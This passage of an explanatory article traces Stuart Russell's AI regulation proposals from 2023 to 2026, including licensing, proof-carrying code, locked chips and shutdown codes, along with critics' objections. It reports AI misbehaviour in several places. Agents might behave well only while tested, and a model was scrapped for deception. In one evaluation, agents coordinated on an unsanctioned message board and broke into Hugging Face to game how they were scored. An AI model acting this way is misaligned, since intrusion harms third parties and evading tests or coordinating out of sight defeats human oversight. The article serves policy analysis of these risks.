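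Carpenter and Ezell also raised a problem for any rule that applies at release. A drug that never reaches the market is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a model can be dangerous before release because someone might steal it. The problem is greater for the danger that worried Russell most, since a system capable of escaping human control could do so from the laboratory. A regulator would learn from the registration of training runs that such a system was under development, but most of Russell's safety requirements applied only once a company wanted to put it on the market. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more practical.

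### Chips that check before they run

Russell aimed his most ambitious proposal at people who would ignore all these rules. He thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments might therefore require the hardware to check each program before running it. Russell wanted computers to run only programs known to be safe, rather than every program not recognized as malicious, as ordinary computers do.

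The simplest check would use a cryptographic signature. An authorized software producer would sign each program with a secret key, and the computer would refuse to run any program without a valid signature. Many web browsers already do something similar. But a signature only shows who approved the program, and somebody has to decide which producers to authorize.

Russell preferred a method called proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The developer attaches a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, for example that it never reads memory belonging to another program. The computer checks the proof against the program and runs the program only if every step holds. Finding the proof can be very hard, but checking it is quick. The method does not depend on the developer's identity or reputation, because the computer rejects any faulty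 proof. Russell liked that this would avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

For this to stop dangerous AI, someone would first have to state the safety property mathematically, which brings back the gap that Russell had admitted. "Does not copy itself to another computer" might be possible to state, but "does not help terrorists" would be far harder. Developers would then have to prove the property for neural networks that they do not understand and that have billions of parameters. They might instead prove something about the ordinary software around the network, such as that it cannot send files, though such a program would be much less useful. The check would also have to cover the network's parameters, which a computer treats as data rather than as a program.

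Chipmakers everywhere would have to cooperate, the check would have to be impossible to disable, and the old machines would have to go out of use. Russell called the switch to new machines a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users, and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that ran only on them. Proof-carrying code had not come into wide use in the 26 years since Necula's paper.

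### Russell, Bengio and Amodei

The three witnesses agreed that Congress should act soon, but they stressed different dangers and wanted different things first.

| | Russell | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern at the hearing | Losing control of AI more capable than people | Both misuse and loss of control | Help with biological weapons |
| Timing | No date | Human-level AI within a few years or decades | Serious biological risk in 2 to 3 years |
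| First request | An agency, and removal of systems that behave unacceptably | Heavy investment in safety | Testing and auditing |
| New agency | Yes | Yes | Willing to use a new or an existing one |

Blumenthal told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Russell neither accepted nor corrected the senator's figure, so the hearing is not evidence that he agreed with it.

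Bengio, like Russell, asked for licenses, and he estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. Because some people would still break the rules, he wanted several secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defenses against rogue AI. Russell proposed the new hardware to address the same problem.

Amodei disagreed with Russell about evidence. He wanted experts to test each new model before release, and warned that without good ways to measure risk, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Russell leaned towards methods that give mathematical guarantees. Testing was the more practical request, since Anthropic had already spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether its models could help someone misuse biology. But Amodei himself expected that some system would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he also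 supported recalls.

### Would licensing protect the big companies?

Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause letter, called AI licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. At the December forum, which Russell also attended, Ng argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that large companies were encouraging fear of AI because licensing would "pull up the ladder" behind them and keep out new competitors.

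Yann LeCun of Meta made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but criticized Russell on different grounds. The Decoder reports that LeCun named Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as exceptions in an academic community that mostly supported open AI research, and said that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. Meta also had an interest in the outcome, because it gave away its models. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology companies on both sides lobbying for rules that suited them.

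Russell's restaurant example does not fully answer this objection. A small business can afford ten permits, but proving that a model will never defame anyone could cost more than most start-ups have. But OpenAI and Google also had a lot to lose from a rule that took misbehaving chatbots off the market, so Russell's version of regulation would hardly have favored them. Blumenthal raised the related danger that companies would come to control the agency itself. He suggested letting citizens sue as a check, and the witnesses nodded.

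### Can anyone enforce it?

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had also criticized the pause letter, argued that licensing would fail because malicious developers would not apply. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they considered having data centers report customers who used a lot of computing power. This might work for a while, but the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best openly available language models at the time, could be trained for less than $1 million. Licensing only the most powerful models would therefore work for "a few years" at most, and policing even those would require extraordinary government powers.

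They also thought licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that one security flaw could affect thousands of apps built on the same model. This is in tension with their claim that nobody could enforce licensing, because a license that everyone can ignore does not keep competitors out. Both claims could still be true if honest companies obeyed the law and criminals did not.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make enforcement harder still. Amodei explained that a company can monitor a model on its own servers, change it or cut off a user, but can do none of this with copies that other people hold. Russell accepted the problem and gave it as a reason to hurry. He also wanted developers who release such models to consider whether they should be liable for misuse. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer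 made a bomb, he said, a warning label would not excuse the company.

In December he proposed that every copy of an open model register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Anyone who can alter a model can probably remove that code, so the idea depends on something like his hardware proposal. Russell would also have valued a few years' delay more than Kapoor and Narayanan would, because he wanted time for research on safe designs. But he had no enforcement method ready for 2023.

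### Innovation, Chernobyl and China

Ng wanted to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. An electric motor can drive a blender, a car or an armed drone, he said, and governments regulate those products without regulating motors. Russell had some sympathy with this view, since nobody would blame the maker of a pocket calculator if someone used it to work out the dose for a biological weapon. But he thought a chatbot that invents a crime and names a real person as the culprit is doing harm itself. The motor comparison also leaves out his greatest worry, a system that pursues its own goals.

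Ng considered that worry far-fetched. In a hypothetical calculation for the forum, he assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system would go rogue with a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it would gain the means to carry out its goal. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million over a century. But the result depends on these guesses, and the last two would be much higher if the rogue system were more capable than everyone trying to stop it, as in Russell's scenario.

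LeCun objected to the timing, saying that regulating AI in 2023 was like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, Gizmodo reported. Russell also used aviation, but to argue that people board planes because they trust a heavily regulated industry. He denied that there was any trade-off between safety and innovation, since an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". That goes too far, because rules that keep a flawed but useful chatbot off the market deprive people of its benefits, even if the added safety justifies the loss.

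His better argument was that a disaster would hurt the industry more than regulation would. He told the World Economic Forum that after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell by a factor of about ten. He concluded that the way to destroy an industry is to leave it unregulated until something terrible happens. Yet in the same interview he said that nuclear power had been regulated from the beginning and had put almost all its effort into safety. Chernobyl supports his claim that one accident can ruin an industry, but it also shows that regulation may not prevent the accident.

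Russell cited the Asilomar meeting as an example of acting early and succeeding. Biologists restricted experiments on disease organisms, and a ban on inheritable changes to the human genome eventually followed. He said these limits had largely held. But the biologists had acted before there was much money in the field, and Berg's warning about commercial interests suggests it might already have been too late for AI.

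Russell answered the objection that China would race ahead by saying that China's own rules were stricter than anything the United States was likely to pass. He had visited the main Chinese institutions working on AGI a month before the hearing, and told senators that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said that Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, and that about 40 of 50 leading start-ups at an event he attended had state security as their main customer. This argument was based on conditions in the summer of 2023 and would weaken if Chinese models caught up.

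Russell also thought countries could reach an agreement regardless of who was ahead, because every government wants to keep AI under human control. Countries had already agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A shared interest may not be enough for AI, however, because a country that slowed down might give its rivals a military advantage, which was not a risk in giving up those chemicals.

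## 2024 to 2026: firmer demands, and how the 2023 claims held up

Russell's demands became stricter after the Senate hearing. In 2023 he had supported a six-month pause and a licensing system. By October 2025 he wanted nobody to build superintelligent AI until there was good reason to think it safe. Some of his 2023 claims held up better than others. In July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers, an act he had wanted the law to forbid. His doubts about LLMs look weaker, because systems built on them have since proved famous mathematical conjectures.

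### From a pause to a prohibition

Russell co-wrote two papers in *Science* in 2024. The first, "Regulating advanced artificial agents", was about AI agents that learn to plan over long periods to maximize a reward. A capable enough agent would have reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. Tests might not reveal this, because an agent that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. Russell and his co-authors, who included Bengio, concluded that governments should not let anyone build such agents beyond a certain level of capability. The second paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

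That August, Russell, Bengio, Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of a California bill, SB 1047. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

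In October 2025 Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. About 800 people had signed, according to Whitworth's interview with Russell for *The Times* that December, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Altman and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

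The pause letter would have stopped work on the next generation of models for six months, regardless of what anyone learned in that time. The 2025 statement had no end date, but it left companies free to keep selling and improving ordinary chatbots. Russell said in January 2026 that he had meant it as a condition developers had to meet first, not as a demand for a ban. Until someone knows how to meet that condition, the effect is the same as a ban. The statement also shares a weakness with the pause letter, since a company may not know before training a model whether it will cross the line.

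Russell still thought someone could eventually meet the condition. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published a book that year arguing that if anyone built superintelligence, everyone would die. Russell, however, told Whitworth that a safe version was possible through a "long, narrow, difficult technology path", which the industry was not following.

### "100,000 to a million times too dangerous"

Russell gave Whitworth a calculation to show how far the industry was from acceptable safety. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he said, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Whitworth lists company leaders' own estimates of the danger, which are far higher: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Musk and 25% from Amodei. Russell concluded that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too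 dangerous to allow".

Simple division gives a much larger answer. Ten percent is 10 million times one in 100 million, and 25% is 250 million times one in a billion. But the nuclear figure is an annual risk, while the leaders' estimates seem to be for the total risk from AI over an unspecified period. Comparing them requires choosing a period and spreading the total over it.

| Leaders' estimate | Risk per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
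|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, all in one year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 25%, all in one year | 25% | 25 million | 250 million |
| 10%, spread over 10 years | 1% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10%, spread over 100 years | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |

Russell's range exactly matches a 10% risk spread over a century. He did not tell Whitworth that he had calculated it this way, and some of these leaders expect the danger within years rather than over a century. If their estimates are right, he probably understated the gap.

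In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That is 10 million times Russell's higher limit, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

The estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes a December 2025 deposition in which lawyers asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. He said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, and that he couldn't say where the widely quoted figures came from. The leaders' estimates also don't all cover the same outcome, since Whitworth describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of "catastrophic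 harm", which is broader than extinction.

Russell's conclusion can hold even if these guesses are far off. If the true risk were a thousand times lower than 10% and spread over a century, it would still be 100 times his higher limit of one in 100 million a year. But until someone finds a way to calculate the risk, no company could show that its system was under that limit, so imposing it amounts to refusing approval.

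### Executives who say they want to stop

Russell blamed governments for allowing the AI race. At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, he called it a "total dereliction of duty" to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He believed that the head of every leading AI company wanted to disarm, but that investors would replace anyone who did so alone. He told NDTV that one of these executives thought the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would make governments regulate.

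Nobody can check what an unnamed executive said in private. But in July, Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* described a podcast in which Russell said that Amodei and Hassabis had both said publicly that year that they would stop if everyone else did.

Russell described the same race to a jury in Oakland, California, on 4 May 2026. Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had helped to found, for allegedly abandoning its promise to remain a nonprofit. Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, and SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported his fee as $5,000 an hour. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and he listed dangers including discrimination and chatbots that draw users into psychosis. His fee is a reason for some caution about his testimony, though he had made most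 of these points for years without being paid to.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the broader argument about AI risk. She told lawyers that the trial was not about whether AI had damaged humanity, and remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that Russell had explained why a race to AGI conflicts with caution, but had not shown that OpenAI broke any particular commitment. Russell had not been hired to examine OpenAI's corporate documents in detail. Musk also wanted Altman off OpenAI's board, and Altman was still its chief executive in September.

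That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing too quickly since the summer for work on preventing risks to keep up. He wanted independent safety assessors inside the companies, shared standards for leading developers in democracies, and an attempt to bring authoritarian countries into a wider agreement. He compared the plan to the safety car in Formula One, which makes every driver slow down without ending the race. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him.

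Russell rejected the comparison in the *Guardian*, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026). He wrote that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed all its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Amodei's approach reminded him of Boeing launching a new plane every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. The pause letter Russell signed in 2023 was also a way to gain time, so this was a change of emphasis. He acknowledged that Amodei wanted safety certificates for models above certain levels of capability, which is close to his own proposal.

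The worry that safety rules would protect the biggest companies also returned. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took Anthropic's warning seriously but cautioned against using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

Russell cited Boeing's 737 Max in reply to critics who say that regulation stifles innovation. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarizes podcasts, he said that Boeing bypassed certification to get the plane to market, two crashes killed 346 people, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation. The comparison is a good illustration of the damage a failure can do, but the American regulator did certify the plane, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. A certificate for AI would mean little if the regulator depended on the developers in the same way.

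### Alignment, open models and locked chips

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He said he had first used the term "value alignment" for AI in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to believe that the solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he called an unattainable goal, as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports.

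The same view had led Russell to assistance games years earlier, though the headline makes it sound like a loss of hope. In a November interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he again recommended machines that stay uncertain about their goals.

His main warning in that interview was about open-weight models. He said that within a year they could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he suggested building a security lock into chips during production, so that nobody could remove it. He also wanted AI agents to have a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

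The lock is a version of his 2023 hardware proposal and has the same gap, since someone must still define which software it should block. It also doesn't fit his deadline, because even if chipmakers agreed at once, most of the world's computers would still have unlocked chips a year later.

### How soon, by his own account

Russell has still not given a year for AGI. When Whitworth first interviewed him, in about 2021, Russell said the existential threat was not a "visceral fear". In December 2025 he said, "It feels quite a lot closer." He was describing how the danger felt, but people often treat the remark as more of a forecast than it is.

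Russell came closest to a forecast in January 2026, when he said his gut feeling was about a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would arrive before investors lost patience, and a 75% chance that the AI investment bubble would burst first. He had told Whitworth that he hoped a burst would bring a decade of respite in which researchers could turn to safer designs.

In February he still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a podcast summary. He argued that the field had spent more than a decade training circuits, which are networks with a fixed arrangement of connections, even though programs can express far more. A program can repeat a step as many times as a problem requires, while a circuit has to contain every step in advance. He thought this helped explain why AI might need billions of examples to learn what a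 person learns from four or five. In his view, making models bigger hid this problem but didn't solve it.

By July he was describing large reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, as having "in principle" no formal limits. This is compatible with his February argument, because running a circuit repeatedly on its own output gives it the repetition it lacked. Having no formal limits does not mean that a model learns efficiently. But he put more weight on the limits in February than in July.

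In the remarks Gardels quotes, Russell distinguished the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier one, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell said most of the people he talked to thought the earlier moment had passed. This is a narrower claim than the one in Gardels's summary, which was that, in Russell's view, AI had now crossed the threshold to loss of control.

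Other forecasts were much more definite. Musk told the Oakland jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) hosted in November, Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and expected full automation of work around 2040.

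### The limits he listed in 2023

Russell told senators in 2023 that LLMs could not deliberate at length before answering and had trouble making complex plans. Reasoning models largely removed the limit on deliberation. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the limit on planning had weakened too.

He had also said that AGI would need a way of learning that lets discoveries build on earlier ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Two months later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem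 in topology. Less than a year earlier, Russell had told Whitworth that LLMs "may have reached pretty much the plateau".

His narrower claim, that LLMs would not become AGI just by getting bigger, has held up better. Reasoning models add a second kind of training that rewards answers a computer can check. Russell had always said that an LLM might be one piece of the puzzle, but he underestimated how much could be done by adding to it. His February suggestion that programmers' gains from AI might be illusory was also soon outdated, as AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code by the end of the year.

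Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Proving a conjecture does not test whether they could achieve something like Russell's example of LIGO, the gravitational wave observatory, which required new physics and decades of work on a physical instrument. No one has produced the design he asked for that is certain to give a system a consistent model of the world.

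Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, but he still expected superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, Russell's criticism of the technology could be sound but a poor guide to how much time is left.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Russell's 2023 list of unacceptable behavior included breaking into other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. METR also found that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

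The break-in looks more like Russell's old King Midas problem than the one he described in 2023, in which LLMs would pick up human goals by imitating human writing. The agents had a task with a score, and they pursued the score by means nobody had approved. The break-in also shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission, which Russell had not predicted.

Russell's rule would have taken the system off the market until OpenAI showed that it would never do this again. But the agents broke in during a test, and release rules don't cover testing, as Carpenter and Ezell had pointed out in 2024. Russell's 2024 *Science* paper offers a better answer because it proposes restrictions on building dangerous agents.

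Dan Bogdanov, who directs the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, argued in ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026) that talk of AI breaking into servers on its own was a smokescreen that hid more ordinary cybersecurity and economic risks and served stock market interests. People had set the agents a hacking exercise, so the agents did not start hacking unprompted. But METR found that they went well beyond the exercise, which makes it hard to dismiss the break-in as publicity. In November, Russell spoke of a "significant loss of control" over AI agents in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). That is a fair description of one episode, but the episode falls far short of people being unable to stop AI at all.

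### What became law

By December 2026 Russell's 2023 proposals had made most progress in the European Union and China, and least in US federal law.

| Proposal | US federal law | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License or registration | No | No license; large developers publish safety plans | No license; developers notify regulators of the largest models | Registration and security assessment for many public AI services |
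| Right to know one is dealing with a machine | No general rule | For some bots | Yes | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Power to withdraw an AI system | No general power | No general power | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of safe behavior before release | No | No | No | No |
| Chips that check software | No | No | No | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent to the agency Russell wanted. The Act does not require proof that a model will never copy itself or break into a computer.

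Russell told Whitworth that China makes companies submit their systems to rigorous government testing, and he used this to rebut the claim that American rules would give China the lead. The Chinese tests mainly check for forbidden content, so they are weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than he suggested. His other argument from 2023, that Chinese developers mostly made inferior copies, is out of date. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems.

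In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Russell had not wanted to depend on lawsuits, which come after the harm.

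Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and President Trump then tried to block such regulation by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. By March 2026 he accepted some rules on popular concerns such as child safety, but in September he called fears of an AI catastrophe fake and said that new laws would help China. SecurityWeek reported that three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue AI agents.

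No global regulator of the kind Russell proposed exists either. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions.
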